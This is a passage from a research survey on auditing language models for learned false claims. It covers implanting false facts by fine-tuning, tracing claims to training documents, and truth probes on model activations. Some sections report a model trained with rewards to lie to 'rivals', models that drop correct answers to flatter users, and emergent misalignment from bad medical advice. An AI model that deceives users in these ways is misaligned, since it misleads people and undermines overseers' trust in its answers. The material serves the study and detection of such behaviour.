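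### When a correct answer hides the change

The gap also occurs in the other direction: a model can still prefer the true answer but choose the false one in a game. With half as many false statements, two small Qwen models still preferred the true capital in 15 of 33 cases. These apparently unaffected facts accounted for 26 of the 63 games that changed from the true card to the false one in the smaller model, and 12 of 18 in the larger. Two models trained on true statements differed in this way in only about 3 and 1.5 games.

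The scores help explain this. On the facts that passed, the smaller model originally scored the true capital 18.4 units of log-probability per token above the false one. After false training, the gap was only 0.15. The test still counted these answers as correct, although the model's preference for the true capital had almost disappeared.

Some false claims appear only when the model writes out an intermediate step. Tian and Rizoiu asked a model with 1.5 billion weights for the currency used in Chile's capital. It gave the Chilean peso when prompted for only the answer, but when prompted to name the capital first, it wrote "Berlin" and then gave the euro. Across 231 questions about a capital's currency or continent, three models trained on false statements gave the answer for the false city 63 times when they named the capital first, and once when they did not. The short answer may have come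 directly from what the model had learned about Chile, without using the capital. Only four questions passed all the researchers' checks, so the experiment shows that this can happen but not how often.

A model may also make poor decisions after its direct answer has been corrected. In one experiment, the false training had replaced all the true statements about the chosen capitals. After further training on the truth, the models preferred the true capital in at least 96.4% of direct tests but won only 10.8% of games, below the 12.5% expected by chance. Control models that had the same correction won 88.4%. The models do not seem to have kept the false belief, since they chose the false capital on only 25 of 825 boards. Their answers to the yes-or-no questions had been much better before the correction but were almost random after it.

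This failure may be specific to the set-up, which involved one small model and three training runs. When the false statements had only been added to the true ones, most of the ability to play remained after correction. Further training on text that left out the chosen countries did not remove the false capitals at all. In one test, false capitals rose from 121 to 146 of 165 answers.

### What a matched control rules out

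Without a control, a tester can mistake the side effects of training for the effects of a false claim. Tian and Rizoiu trained a Llama model only on true capitals, then asked it to choose between options A and B. It gave no valid reply to any of 768 questions, although it had learned all the capitals, because the training had damaged its ability to follow the format.

In the bushfire experiment, the control models trained on corrected posts or neutral text rarely claimed that police had arrested people for arson, so the models are unlikely to have made this claim without the false posts. When asked for a public briefing, the models trained on false posts made the claim in seven of nine answers, while the controls made it in none. The paper's main text lists a Qwen3.5 model, but its appendix lists the smaller Qwen2.5-1.5B.

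After training on the false posts, the models produced 15 answers containing the claim that police had arrested people for arson, but only 7 repeated the figure of 183. Others gave the number as 13 or 133, so a search for 183 would have missed more than half of the 15. To find out which part of the posts led to the claim, Tian and Rizoiu combined the true number (24) or the inflated one (183) with accurate or false wording. When the passages falsely described arrests for arson, the claim appeared in 7 of 12 answers with the true number and 8 of 12 with the inflated one. When the passages gave 183 but described the legal action accurately, the claim never appeared, though 5 of 12 answers repeated the number. An audit therefore needs to check the events described in a model's answers as well as the figures.

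As training continued, the models trained on false posts went from giving 183 as the number of people charged in 22 of 48 replies to giving it in 3. But they often gave 133 instead, which is also far too high. Tian and Rizoiu checked whether each reply fell on the correct side of two thresholds, 50 and 100, and at the end these models were wrong in 86 of 96 comparisons. The models trained on neutral text made 68 errors and those trained on corrected posts made 48, so much of the problem did not come from the false posts.

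A general benchmark cannot replace these tests. Tian and Rizoiu trained a model to place the spleen on the wrong side of the body, and it answered all 12 of their questions about the location incorrectly. Only two of the 14,042 questions in MMLU, a broad academic test, ask where the spleen is, and the model answered both correctly.

### A minimal audit

None of these studies tested how short an audit can be, but their results suggest what it should include. The tester should ask an open question in at least three wordings, repeat each about ten times, and add a free-writing request that does not mention the claim. The tester should also set at least two tasks whose outcome depends on the claim, including one that requires the model to write out its steps, and finish with two rebuttals. Someone has to read the answers for meaning, because a keyword search would miss those that mention the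 arson arrests but give a different number.

Probes and scores based on many related questions are useful but optional in a minimal audit, which does need some comparison. The best is a matched control, but training one requires access to the weights or a fine-tuning service and, for a claim learned in pretraining, repeating that training with changed text. Anyone testing a commercial chatbot will usually have to use a similar true fact, an invented subject and a second model instead. These comparisons can show that the answer isn't a guess or the result of a general habit of agreeing, but showing that the model learned the claim from a particular text requires evidence from the training documents.

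## Finding the training documents behind a claim

Once an audit has confirmed that a model holds the knuckle claim, tracing the claim could mean finding the training documents that contain its words, the ones that support it, or the ones that made the model more likely to state it. A page headed "Does cracking your knuckles cause arthritis? No" contains the words but contradicts the claim. A page warning that knuckle-crackers end up with swollen, painful joints supports the claim but never mentions arthritis. A page about typing and arthritis might have made the model more likely to answer "arthritis" to questions about hands, even if the page doesn't mention knuckles.

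Text search can find documents that contain the claim's wording, and a reader can judge which documents support the claim. Showing that a document changed the model requires comparing the model with one trained without that document, or estimating what the comparison would show. *Data Attribution Should Steer Pretraining* (Matlin, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes *corroborative* attribution, the search for sources that support an output, from *contributive* attribution, the study of how training data shaped the model.

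The two differ most for popular claims. Suppose that 7,000 of 10,000 pages name arthritis and a model reproduces this proportion. Removing one of the 7,000 lowers the probability of "arthritis" from 0.7 to 0.69997. No single page had a noticeable effect, although the model learned the claim from all of them together. Looking for one responsible document makes more sense when few documents make the claim.

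### Searching for the words

A program can't read trillions of tokens for every search, so it needs an index. *Infini-gram* (Liu, Min and colleagues, 2024) uses a *suffix array*, which lists every position in the text, sorted alphabetically by the words that start there. If the words of "knuckles crack because knuckles crack loudly" are numbered from 1 to 6, the sorted list is 3, 2, 5, 1, 4, 6. The two places where "knuckles crack" begins, 1 and 4, are next to each other in the list, as all occurrences of a phrase are. The program therefore only has to find the first and last occurrences, which it does by repeatedly halving the list. For 1.4 trillion tokens, that takes about 40 halvings for each end. Infini-gram counts a phrase in less than 20 milliseconds on average.

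Liu and colleagues indexed four open collections, including The Pile and Dolma. Their engine can also combine phrases, for example to find documents that contain "arthritis" and either "knuckle" or "knuckles". This finds more documents than searching for one sentence, but it returns documents that debunk the claim along with those that assert it.

OLMoTrace begins with the model's answer, so the investigator doesn't have to guess which phrase to search for. Liu, Blanton and colleagues (2025), in *OLMoTrace*, built it for the OLMo models from the Allen Institute for AI, which publishes their training data. For the largest of these models, it searches 3.2 billion documents containing 4.6 trillion tokens, including the post-training data. It works in five steps:

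1. Find the longest stretches of the answer that appear word for word in the training data. A stretch can't run past the end of a sentence.
2. Multiply together the overall frequencies of the tokens in each stretch, and keep the stretches with the lowest products. These tend to be long or unusual. An answer of 458 tokens, the average in a test on 98 conversations, leaves at most 23 stretches.
3. Fetch up to ten documents for each stretch.
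4. Merge overlapping stretches and repeated documents.
5. Rank the documents with BM25, a standard search formula that scores a document by the words it shares with a query and gives rare words more weight.

The most demanding steps took about 4.5 seconds per answer. GPT-4o rated the relevance of the top document at an average of 1.82 on a scale from 0 to 3, so even the best match was often only partly relevant. Liu and colleagues warn users not to treat a match as a cause of the answer, or even as evidence that the answer is correct.

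Exact matching also works poorly when the wording changes. *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) tested OLMoTrace on code in which variable and function names had been changed. OLMoTrace did well on pieces of 7 tokens, which seldom contained a changed name, but on pieces longer than 15 tokens it ranked the true source far lower than a competing method did. Reworded false claims are likely to cause the same difficulty, as when answers in Tian and Rizoiu's experiment repeated the arson story but left out its number. If models learn facts better from varied wording than from exact copies, the documents that teach a claim most effectively may also be the hardest to find by exact matching.

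### Estimating influence from gradients

An *influence function* estimates how a model's loss on a chosen output would change if one training document had counted slightly more. It needs no retraining. If the chosen output is the false claim, the estimate is

change in the claim's loss ≈ −(gradient of the claim) · (inverse curvature) · (gradient of the document)

A *gradient* lists, for each weight, how fast the loss on a text changes as that weight changes. If the gradients for a document and a claim point in similar directions, training on the document also lowers the claim's loss and so makes the claim more probable. The *curvature*, or Hessian matrix, measures how sharply the loss on the whole training set rises when the weights move. In directions where it rises sharply, one document can't move the weights far, because that would raise the loss on the rest of the training data.

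Suppose a model had only two weights and the claim's gradient was (2, 2). Document A has the gradient (3, 0) and document B has (0, 4). Without the curvature, B looks more influential, because the dot product of its gradient with the claim's is 8, while A's is 6. If the curvature is 1 for the first weight and 4 for the second, dividing each weight's contribution by its curvature leaves A at 6 and reduces B to 2. Document A would then lower the claim's loss by three times as much as B.

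For a model with eight billion weights, the full curvature matrix would have 64 quintillion entries, so researchers approximate it. In *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* (2023), Grosse and colleagues used EK-FAC, which treats each layer separately and builds its curvature from much smaller matrices. This let them study models with billions of weights, but they searched only a small part of the training text and examined few outputs.

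The formula describes a slight change in a document's weight, near the end point of training. Deleting thousands of documents is a different kind of change, which might have altered the course of training. Matlin and colleagues warn that an estimate for one kind of change doesn't justify conclusions about another, and that summing the scores of individual documents doesn't give the effect of the group.

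### Influence across a whole pretraining corpus

In *Scalable Influence and Fact Tracing for Large Language Model Pretraining*, Chang, Rajagopal and colleagues (2024) extended the search to a model's entire pretraining data. They trained a model with eight billion weights on C4, an open collection of web text with 365 million passages. Their method, TrackStar, computes a gradient for each passage and scales down the parts that correspond to weights whose gradients are usually large. It then compresses the result to 65,536 numbers by random projection, which roughly preserves the angles between gradients. Another correction reduces the effect of features the test questions share, such as their template. TrackStar then gives every gradient the same magnitude, because long, irrelevant passages would otherwise dominate the ranking. It scores each passage by the dot product of its gradient with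 the answer's gradient.

The team compared TrackStar with BM25 on 5,415 facts, such as the country where a college is located. They checked whether each method's top ten results included a passage stating the fact. To measure influence, they gave the finished model one more training step on each retrieved passage and recorded the average change in the probability of the correct answer.

| Text searched | Method | Facts with a supporting passage in the top ten | Average rise in the answer's probability |
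|---|---|---|---|
| 19.6 million Wikipedia sentences | BM25 | 77.3% | 0.41 points |
| 19.6 million Wikipedia sentences | TrackStar | 49.6% | 0.90 points |
| 365 million C4 passages | BM25 | 84.5% | 0.83 points |
| 365 million C4 passages | TrackStar | 51.5% | 2.11 points |

BM25 was better at finding passages that state the fact, and TrackStar was better at finding passages that raise the probability of the answer when the model trains on them. Even training on Wikipedia sentences already labelled as stating the fact raised that probability by only 0.52 points. For the statement that the Munich Symphony Orchestra comes from Germany, TrackStar's top passage was a listing for a recording by the Amsterdam Baroque Orchestra. Such passages may teach a model what kind of answer fits, or make a common answer more likely in general. Other passages support a fact indirectly, as when a report that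 a Dutch writer was born in Amsterdam helps a model predict his native language.

The test of influence somewhat favours TrackStar, because both the ranking and the extra training step start from the finished model. Neither measures the effect a passage had when the model first trained on it. Chang and colleagues suggest that models learn very common facts early, and that the passages they learned them from then produce only small gradients. The same could happen with a popular misconception, so a low score at the end of training does not rule out a document's influence. They also found that TrackStar retrieved more passages that state the fact as models grew and trained for longer, so the gap may be smaller in current models.

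Their analysis of wrong answers comes closest to tracing false claims. For 1,592 questions the model got wrong, they searched for passages that influenced the wrong answer. In 28.5% of cases, the top ten passages included at least one that appeared to support the answer, but many of these answers were acceptable alternatives. For example, the model called Ricky Gervais an actor when the answer key had "comedian". Far more of the retrieved passages matched only part of the question or answer, which suggests that the model was often guessing. These were obscure trivia questions, so a set of popular misconceptions would probably turn up more passages that state the error.

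### Newer ways of ranking sources

In most of these tests, nobody knows which document taught the model a fact. Li, Banburski-Fahey and Lanier (2026) avoided this problem in *DataDignity* by inventing an encyclopedia. They had language models write 3,537 articles about people, places and things that don't exist, then continued pretraining nine chat models on these articles and rewritten versions of them. They asked the chat models questions that had not appeared in training and tried to trace each answer to the right article.

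The hardest distractors were *anti-documents*, which keep an article's subject and much of its wording but remove or change the facts needed for the answer. Debunkings make a false claim harder to trace in a similar way, because they share a subject and many words with the documents that assert it.

Li and colleagues used the best of eleven standard search methods for each model and type of question as the baseline. On average, these baselines placed a correct source in the top ten for 37.3% of answers. A ranker trained on known pairs of answers and sources, using text and the model's activations, raised this to 52.2%. Its success rate was 77.2% for plainly worded questions but only 17.7% for indirect ones. A method that combined text similarity with activations and needed no such training averaged 42.3%, though its performance came mostly from text similarity.

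The ranker had to choose among only a few thousand articles and their variants, and it learned from other articles in the same invented encyclopedia. A real investigator has billions of documents to search and usually no known pairs to learn from. Li and colleagues also caution that a high rank is evidence of support but does not prove that the document caused the answer.

Another approach is to train the model on its own answer and measure how its loss on the training documents changes. In *Data Attribution in Large Language Models via Bidirectional Gradient Optimization*, Berdoz, Lanzendörfer and colleagues (2026) train two copies of a model for ten steps each, one to make the answer more probable and the other to make it less probable. They then rank every training passage by how much its loss differs between the copies. This assumes that training on a passage affects the answer about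 as much as training on the answer affects the passage.

In a small GPT-2-style model trained on 230 million tokens of Wikipedia text, a training step on the method's top ten passages changed the probability of the answer by 77.7% on average, compared with 57.0% for BM25's passages and 8.9% for TrackStar's. BM25 did better when the comparison used only the top passage. TrackStar's passages did no better than random ones, but the test left out the correction for what the questions have in common.

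The method could also score a page that debunks a false claim as highly as one that promotes it, because both the ranking and the test ignore whether a passage makes the claim more or less likely. Berdoz and colleagues checked their rankings by retraining the model without the chosen passages. Removing the passages their method chose raised the loss on the answer more than removing those chosen by the other methods. However, the check covered only four samples from a model trained on literary texts and included no factual claims.

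A developer could instead prepare for tracing before training starts. In *DEBUGLM* (Mo, Liu and colleagues, 2026), two models with eight billion weights learned to add a tag naming the source dataset whenever a special marker appeared in the prompt. Across five datasets, the tags were correct about 96% of the time. A separate classifier with one billion weights, trained to identify the dataset from the answer, was correct about 98% of the time.

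The classifier's success shows that a tag can be right just because the answer resembles a dataset. When Mo and colleagues changed the questions so that the answer was a single letter, the outside methods failed while the tags stayed accurate. The tagged models had therefore learned more than a style of answering, but they could still have recognised the topic from the question. Each tag also identifies only a whole dataset, so a tag for "web text" would be of little help with the knuckle claim. The method works only on models whose developers trained them to produce tags.

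### Linking documents to parts of the network

Chen, Luo and Pan (2026), in *Mechanistic Data Attribution*, asked which training data produced a particular part of a network. They replaced the loss on an output with a measure of how well that part performs its function, and used gradients only for that part's weights. They applied this method to *induction heads*, attention heads that help a model continue a repeated pattern. If a text contains "A B" and then another "A", such a head makes the model more likely to predict "B" next.

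The team tested the rankings by retraining four small models with 14 million to 160 million weights. Leaving out the most influential samples delayed or weakened the heads' development, while repeating those samples sped it up. These samples made up at most a tenth of the data from the period when the heads form. Leaving out or repeating random samples had little effect. Many of the most influential samples were repetitive, such as XML code and strings of the same few letters.

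The heads eventually became about equally strong whether or not the model had seen the influential samples, because it learned the same skill more slowly from the rest of the data. A model might likewise still learn a false claim that is repeated across the web, even if the most influential pages are removed. In principle, the method could also trace the MLP layers that supply "arthritis" after "knuckles", but the retraining experiments covered only attention heads with general functions.

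### Tracing one claim through an open model

OLMo 2 suits a full investigation because its weights and training data are both public. If the audit described earlier shows that the model has learned the knuckle claim, the investigator can start by running OLMoTrace on several of its answers to find phrases people actually use. A broader search would then combine terms such as "cracking", "popping", "knuckles" and "finger joints" with "arthritis" and "joint damage".

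The next step is to count how many of the documents assert the claim and how many deny it. A sample can be enough to estimate these counts. In *Diagnosing our datasets*, Jia, Sontag and Agrawal (2025) estimated how often a medical abbreviation has a certain meaning. They took up to 500 documents containing the abbreviation, had GPT-4o judge whether each one used that meaning, and multiplied the share that did by the total number of documents containing the abbreviation.

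Suppose, with invented numbers, that a search finds 40,000 documents about knuckles and arthritis. In a random sample of 500, 150 assert the claim, 250 deny it and 100 do neither. This suggests that about 12,000 of the 40,000 documents assert the claim, with a sampling error of about 1,600 either way, and about 20,000 deny it. The investigator should check some of the judgements by hand, and should count copies of the same page separately from independently written pages. If the model makes the claim even though denials outnumber assertions overall, assertions may be more common in contexts that resemble the question.

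Jia and colleagues also studied 12 disputed medical claims, such as a link between vaccines and autism, in open models including an earlier OLMo. They found that a non-negligible share of the documents supported the claims and that the models could repeat the claims. Some of their prompts presupposed the claim by asking how one thing causes another, so sycophancy could explain some of the false answers.

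The investigator can then rank the documents by influence. Tracing the difference between the log-probabilities of "arthritis" and "no harm" is better than tracing the false answer alone, because the effect of a page that makes all talk of knuckles more likely should then mostly cancel out. A full index would take a lot of storage. TrackStar's index of C4 took up 87 terabytes, and at the same size per document, an index of OLMo 2's training data would take up about 750 terabytes. To save storage, the investigator can rank only the documents found by the search, along with a random sample of others as a baseline. The sample would probably miss most of the influential pages that the search did not find.

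None of this would prove that the documents taught OLMo the claim. To prove it, researchers would have to retrain the model with neutral text of the same length in place of those documents, then run the same audit on the new model. They should also train a comparison model without an equal number of randomly chosen documents. Both versions need several training runs, since chance alone can change how often a model repeats a claim. Researchers would probably use a smaller model, or restart from a copy saved before most of the documents appeared, but neither result would be certain to hold for the full model.

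Removing only the highest-ranked documents may not be enough. Matlin and colleagues describe an experiment by Coalson and colleagues on toxic language in a model with 160 million weights. Removing the 10% of documents with the highest influence scores cut toxicity by 10% at most. Removing half of all documents cut it by 33%, but made the model noticeably worse at predicting ordinary text. The scores had picked up common words and odd tokens in harmless documents as well as toxic content. One false claim should be less widely spread than toxicity, but the experiment is a good reason to remove every assertion of the claim that the search can find. If the retrained model still names arthritis, the search may have missed reworded pages, or the model may be inferring the answer from related text.

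### When the training data are closed

Developers of most commercial models don't release their training text. *Tracing the Data Trail* (Hohensinner, Mutlu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 95 publications, identifies this secrecy as a central obstacle to tracing, because a model's weights contain no links back to its sources.

*Exploring Training Data Attribution under Limited Access Constraints* (Zhang, Deng and colleagues, 2025) examines what outsiders can do when the model is hidden. The researchers trained a substitute model on the same data and used it to compute influence scores. The scores were useful if the substitute had the same general architecture as the hidden model, even if its size differed. They were not useful if the architecture differed, even when the researchers could query the hidden model and train the substitute to imitate its outputs. An outsider can reasonably assume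 that a commercial chatbot is a transformer. The bigger problem is that the study gave outsiders the full training data, which people investigating a chatbot rarely have.

An outsider can still search Common Crawl or an open collection for the claim. Finding it on thousands of old pages shows that the developer could have collected it, but filters may have removed those pages. A distinctive mistake is better evidence. If a model with search turned off repeatedly gives the same odd figure or misspelled name, and only one group of related pages contains it, the model probably learned it from those pages or from text derived from them. A common false belief, such as the idea that cracking your knuckles causes arthritis, is harder to trace because it appears on many unrelated pages.

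Another option is *membership inference*, which uses a model's outputs to estimate whether a document was in its training set. Even a correct result wouldn't show whether that document taught the model the claim. Zhang and colleagues expect disclosure laws to help, and cite the EU's AI Act, which requires providers of general-purpose models to publish summaries of their training data. A summary might show that a developer used a certain forum, but an investigator can't use it to search the training data for a sentence or calculate a document's influence.

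## Reading truth and falsehood from the model's activations

An investigator who cannot search a model's training data may still be able to download its weights and examine its activations. A model that outputs the claim that knuckle-cracking causes arthritis might represent that claim internally as true or as false. The output alone isn't enough to tell which, and the two cases call for different repairs. Researchers usually distinguish them with a *truth probe*, the kind of classifier that Slocum and colleagues trained to test their implanted claims.

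### Building a truth probe

Researchers start with short statements that people have labelled true or false, for example about cities, inventors or chemical symbols. They run each statement through the model and record the residual stream at the last token, because attention lets that position draw on all the earlier words. To choose a layer, Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Probing the Geometry of Truth*, divided the variance between the true and false groups by the variance within each group and picked the layer with the highest ratio. In a Llama 3.1 model with eight billion weights, this was layer 12.

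The simplest classifier uses the difference between two averages. If μ_T is the average activation vector for the true statements and μ_F the average for the false ones, the probe's direction is

d = μ_T − μ_F

and the score of a new statement with activation *x* is

score = d · (x − (μ_T + μ_F)/2)

A positive score means *x* lies on the true side of the midpoint. Suppose each activation had only two numbers, with μ_T = (2, 3) and μ_F = (0, 2). The direction is then (2, 1) and the midpoint is (1, 2.5). A statement with the activation (2, 1) scores 2 × 1 + 1 × (−1.5) = 0.5, so the probe classifies it as true.

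*Logistic regression*, the other common choice, also uses a direction *w* and an offset *b*, which it adjusts to fit the labels. It estimates the probability that a statement is true as 1/(1 + e^−(w·x + b)). Unlike the difference of means, it can give less weight to numbers that vary for reasons unrelated to truth.

The researchers then test the probe on topics left out of its training. They usually report the *AUROC*, the probability that a random true statement scores higher than a random false one. Guessing gives 0.5, a perfect ranking gives 1, and a value near 0 means the probe ranks the statements backwards.

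A good score also has to be checked against controls. One is to train the same probe on shuffled labels, to see how well it can fit meaningless ones. Another is to replace the model's weights with random numbers. When Bao and colleagues did this, four kinds of probe scored between 0.50 and 0.58 on statements about animals, compared with 1.0 on the real model. The signal therefore came from something the model had learned in pretraining, though this could be something other than truth, such as how plausible a sentence sounds.

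### Early probes and the problem of negation

In *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision* (2022), Burns and colleagues searched without labels for a truth direction, on which the two answers to a yes-or-no question get opposite values. In *The Internal State of an LLM Knows When It's Lying* (2023), Azaria and Mitchell instead trained a small neural network on labelled statements. Marks and Tegmark then argued in *The Geometry of Truth* (2023) that a single direction is enough, because a flat boundary separates true statements from false ones across many topics.

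Levinstein and Herrmann objected in *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models* (2024) that probes trained on affirmative statements failed on negated ones. A probe that detects truth should classify "Paris is not the capital of France" as false. If it doesn't, it may only have learned to associate "Paris" with "France".

Bao and colleagues repeated this test with eight Llama models and six topics, and concluded that the failure occurs mainly in weaker models. Probes trained on affirmative statements failed on all six negated topics in the two smallest Llama 2 models. They succeeded on four topics in the mid-sized models and on all six in the chat version of Llama 3.1 with 70 billion weights. But any AUROC above 0.5, the score expected from random guessing, counted as success. This is a reason to test any probe for the knuckle claim on its negation too, "Cracking your knuckles does not cause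 arthritis", and check that it scores one as true and the other as false.

### Why a truth direction could form

Next-word training does not reward truth as such, so it is not obvious why a model would encode whether a statement is true. Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues propose in *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models* (2025) that true statements tend to occur with other true statements, and false statements with other false ones. For example, a page that calls the moon landing a hoax is more likely than most to add that the Earth is flat. A model that represents the first claim as false can better predict the second.

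The benefit is easy to calculate in a simplified case. Suppose that each document states two facts, and that both are correct in 80% of documents and random in the rest. A model that knows the facts, but does not track whether the first statement was correct, has to give the correct second answer a probability of about 0.8 and spread the other 0.2 over the alternatives. A model that does track it can give the correct answer nearly 1 after a true statement, and spread its probability evenly after a false one. If there are very many possible answers, this lowers the penalty by −log 0.8, or 0.22, in the correct documents and by −log 0.2, or 1.61, in the others. The average saving is

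0.8 × 0.22 + 0.2 × 1.61 = 0.50

The saving is largest, at 0.69, when half the documents are correct. It falls to 0.06 when 99% are.

Ravfogel and colleagues trained a one-layer transformer on such documents, 99% of which were correct. The model memorised the facts within about 1,000 training steps and at first predicted the correct second answer even after a false statement. A probe could separate true contexts from false ones only after about 7,500 steps. At roughly the same time, the model began to assign a lower probability to the correct answer after a false statement, which lowered its loss.

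A simplified version of the model shows how this could work. The layer retrieves the answer it has stored for the subject and subtracts the answer given in the text. If the two answers match, much of the sum cancels out, leaving a shorter vector. A standard step called *normalisation* then rescales every vector to the same length. This enlarges what remains in the shorter vector, including the prediction for the next fact, so a flat boundary can separate true contexts from false ones.

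Ordinary small transformers trained on pairs of factual sentences went through the same two phases. In a pretrained Llama 3 model, the correct answer to a question was about 4.5 times less probable after two false sentences than after two true ones. This drop fits the hypothesis but doesn't show that the model learned the habit in the proposed way.

The evidence that falsehoods cluster in real text is also limited. In 2,913 news articles, two events from the same article were both labelled certainly false about twice as often as expected by chance. But these labels record whether an article presents an event as having happened, not whether the article is accurate.

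In this account, "true" means the answer the training text usually gives for a subject. If 70 of 100 pages say that cracking your knuckles causes arthritis, the same mechanism would presumably put that claim on the true side.

### Different kinds of truth

*The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a probe trained on one kind of truth also works on others. It covered five kinds: definitions, empirical facts, logical inferences, facts within fiction, and ethical judgements. In a Llama 3.3 model with 70 billion weights, a probe trained on any one of the five generally worked well on the others.

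These probes did much worse when a model changed its answer to please a user. The researchers first asked science and mathematics questions neutrally, then repeated them with a note in which the user claimed expertise, such as a mathematics PhD, and gave an answer. They counted a reply as a sycophantic lie if the model dropped its original answer for the user's. Probes trained on the five kinds of truth separated these lies from honest replies with an AUROC of only about 0.55. A probe trained on all the types of data together did well on every type, so some direction does cover sycophantic lies, but training on ordinary statements alone did not find it.

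Ying and colleagues conclude that models have truth directions ranging from some that apply almost everywhere to some that apply to one subject. Post-training seems to affect how these directions are arranged. Probes trained on the factual kinds of truth scored 0.74 on sycophantic lies in the base version of the 70-billion-parameter model, but 0.62 in the chat version.

They could predict how well a probe would transfer by comparing its direction, *a*, with the direction *b* of a probe trained on the new data:

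similarity = aᵀΣb / √(aᵀΣa × bᵀΣb)

Here Σ is the covariance matrix of the new activations, which describes how much they vary in each direction. If *a* is (1, 1) and *b* is (1, −1), their ordinary cosine similarity is 0. But if the variance of the first number is nine times that of the second, the weighted similarity is (9 − 1)/10 = 0.8, because the outputs of both probes vary mostly with the first number. The weighted similarity explained 98% of the variation in transfer between datasets, compared with 56% for the ordinary cosine.

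The investigator should first apply the probe to plain statements of the knuckle claim. If a user has already said that cracking her knuckles gave her arthritis, a probe trained on ordinary facts may miss that the model is only agreeing with her.

### Probes that learn the expected answer

A probe can also learn the wrong property when two labels always coincide in its training data. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (Jayabahu, 2026) demonstrates this with a game. The system prompt states a secret value, 0 or 1, and the user claims to be an ally or a rival. The model should tell an ally the true value and a rival the opposite. The letters that stand for 0 and 1 change every time, so the probe can't succeed by predicting which letter comes next.

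Jayabahu used rewards to train a nine-billion-parameter Gemma 2 model until it lied to rivals every time. A probe trained only on conversations with allies had an AUROC of 0.006 on conversations with rivals, so it ranked them almost perfectly backwards. With allies, the true value and the expected answer are always the same, so the probe's training data could not determine which one it would follow. With rivals they are opposites, so a probe that follows the expected answer gets the truth backwards. A new probe trained on both kinds of conversation, labelled with the true value, scored 1.000 on the same activations, so the first probe's score is not evidence that the model had learned to hide the truth.

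The second probe had about twice as many training examples, so separating the two labels may not explain all of the improvement. The secret value was also in the prompt, so the probe may have read a copy of it. The experiment shows that a backwards result does not prove the truth is gone, but it is weaker evidence about facts that a model has to recall from its weights.

Another problem is that retraining the probe for each comparison can change the result. Jayabahu gave a Llama model the same task with different system prompts. For one prompt, a newly trained probe scored 0.080 on conversations with rivals, while a probe kept from a reference prompt scored 0.986 on the same conversations. Both probes had scored perfectly on new conversations with allies. An investigator who compares a model trained on false documents with its matched control should therefore report results from one fixed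 probe as well as from probes trained separately on each model.

### The world's truth or the model's belief

A probe could track either what is true or what the model believes, and these differ when the model has learned a falsehood. They match for most statements used to train probes, such as "Paris is the capital of France", so Jayabahu's argument applies here too, and the labels cannot determine which one the probe has learned. Only statements that the model is wrong about can distinguish the two.

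A probe can only use information that is in the activations. If a model was trained only on the false version of a claim, and nothing else it learned contradicts that version, no probe can recover the truth. Slocum and colleagues' probes usually classified implanted claims as true, which is consistent with this limit.

Sutradhar and Roger found a similar result without a truth probe, by translating activations into words. In a model trained on documents about one false fact, words such as "false" and "wrong" were rare for that fact but common for other false facts, so the training had not stopped the model from registering falsehoods in general. The comparison is imperfect because the researchers had to use another model's answers for the other facts.

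A probe is therefore better evidence of what a model has learned than of what is true. Popular misconceptions are harder to interpret than implanted claims, because a model has usually read both the claim and its denials. None of the experiments described here tested whether a probe follows the more common version in such cases. To find out, researchers could train a probe on ordinary facts and test it on misconceptions that the model repeats. A high score for the claim that cracking your knuckles causes arthritis would suggest that the model represents it as true, although it could also mean only that the claim sounds plausible.

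### Role-play and harmful advice

A model playing Charles Darwin may say that light travels through an invisible substance called the ether. In *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026) asked whether such role-play changes what the model represents as true. For each of 15 historical characters, they wrote statements that people of the time believed but that are false today.

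The researchers compared several ways of creating a character. One was fine-tuning on 300 answers written in the character's voice. A more intensive method, Open Character Training, first trained the model to prefer answers that fit a written description of the character's outlook, then trained it on the character's descriptions of itself. The researchers also trained models on bad medical advice. Such narrow training can make a model give harmful answers about unrelated subjects, an effect called *emergent misalignment*.

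To compare models, they rescaled the probe scores so that known false statements averaged 0 and known true ones averaged 1:

rescaled score = (score − average for false) / (average for true − average for false)

They also challenged the models' false claims and asked questions whose answers depended on those claims. The results for the 70-billion-weight Llama model were as follows.

| Training | Rise in probe score of false statements | Claims defended when challenged | Claims used in later reasoning |
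|---|---|---|---|
| Answers in character | 0.05 | 14% | 35% |
| Open Character Training | 0.12 | 62% | 70% |
| Bad medical advice | 0.28 | 56% | 82% |

The model fine-tuned on in-character answers could imitate Darwin convincingly, but its activations hardly changed. When challenged, it usually retracted the false claims, while it defended true claims from the same period 65% of the time. Training on bad medical advice changed the probe scores much more, though it wasn't meant to teach any historical claims.

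The table's rows use different statements. The first two concern the characters' beliefs. The rise of 0.28 is for statements that deny or endorse historical atrocities, while the behavioural figures for that model cover 13 categories of statement. The probe score for Open Character Training also seems to come from a different layer. The table is therefore better evidence for the contrast between shallow role-play and the other two methods than for exact comparisons.

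Most of these scores came from probes trained separately on each model, the practice Jayabahu warns about. Sturgeon and colleagues also applied the original model's probe to the models trained on bad medical advice and found equal or larger rises, so retraining the probes does not explain the rises in those models.

Probe scores and behaviour were only loosely related for individual statements. The models defended about 7% of claims with a probe score one standard deviation below the average, and 27% of those with a score one standard deviation above it. So a probe score can add to the evidence from an audit, but it can't replace challenging the model's answer.

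### Right answers that the model does not give

A model can also encode a correct answer that it never writes. In *Inside-Out* (2025), Gekhman and colleagues used a model's activations to score possible answers. In some cases, these scores ranked the correct answer above every wrong candidate, although the model had not produced that answer in 1,000 attempts.

Such knowledge may also be visible in the model's scores for its possible answers. In *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?*, Villuri, Shaik and Doboli (2026) asked a Qwen model with 600 million weights whether each of 1,200 conclusions followed from its premises. Half did, but the model always answered "yes". A probe distinguished valid from invalid conclusions with an AUROC of 0.96. The gap between the model's scores for "yes" and "no" did almost as well, at 0.89. It tended to be larger for valid conclusions, although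 "yes" scored higher even for invalid ones. Requiring a larger gap before counting an answer as "yes" raised accuracy from 50% to 81% without changing the weights.

In the eight-billion-weight version, the probe beat these scores by only 0.008. Villuri and colleagues also found that, when models write their own answers, ten simple features of the text could match or beat a probe. Before concluding that a model's activations encode a truth about knuckles that is missing from its output, an investigator should check whether "no harm" already has a high output probability. These experiments used logic problems, though, and the probe's advantage may be larger for recalled facts.

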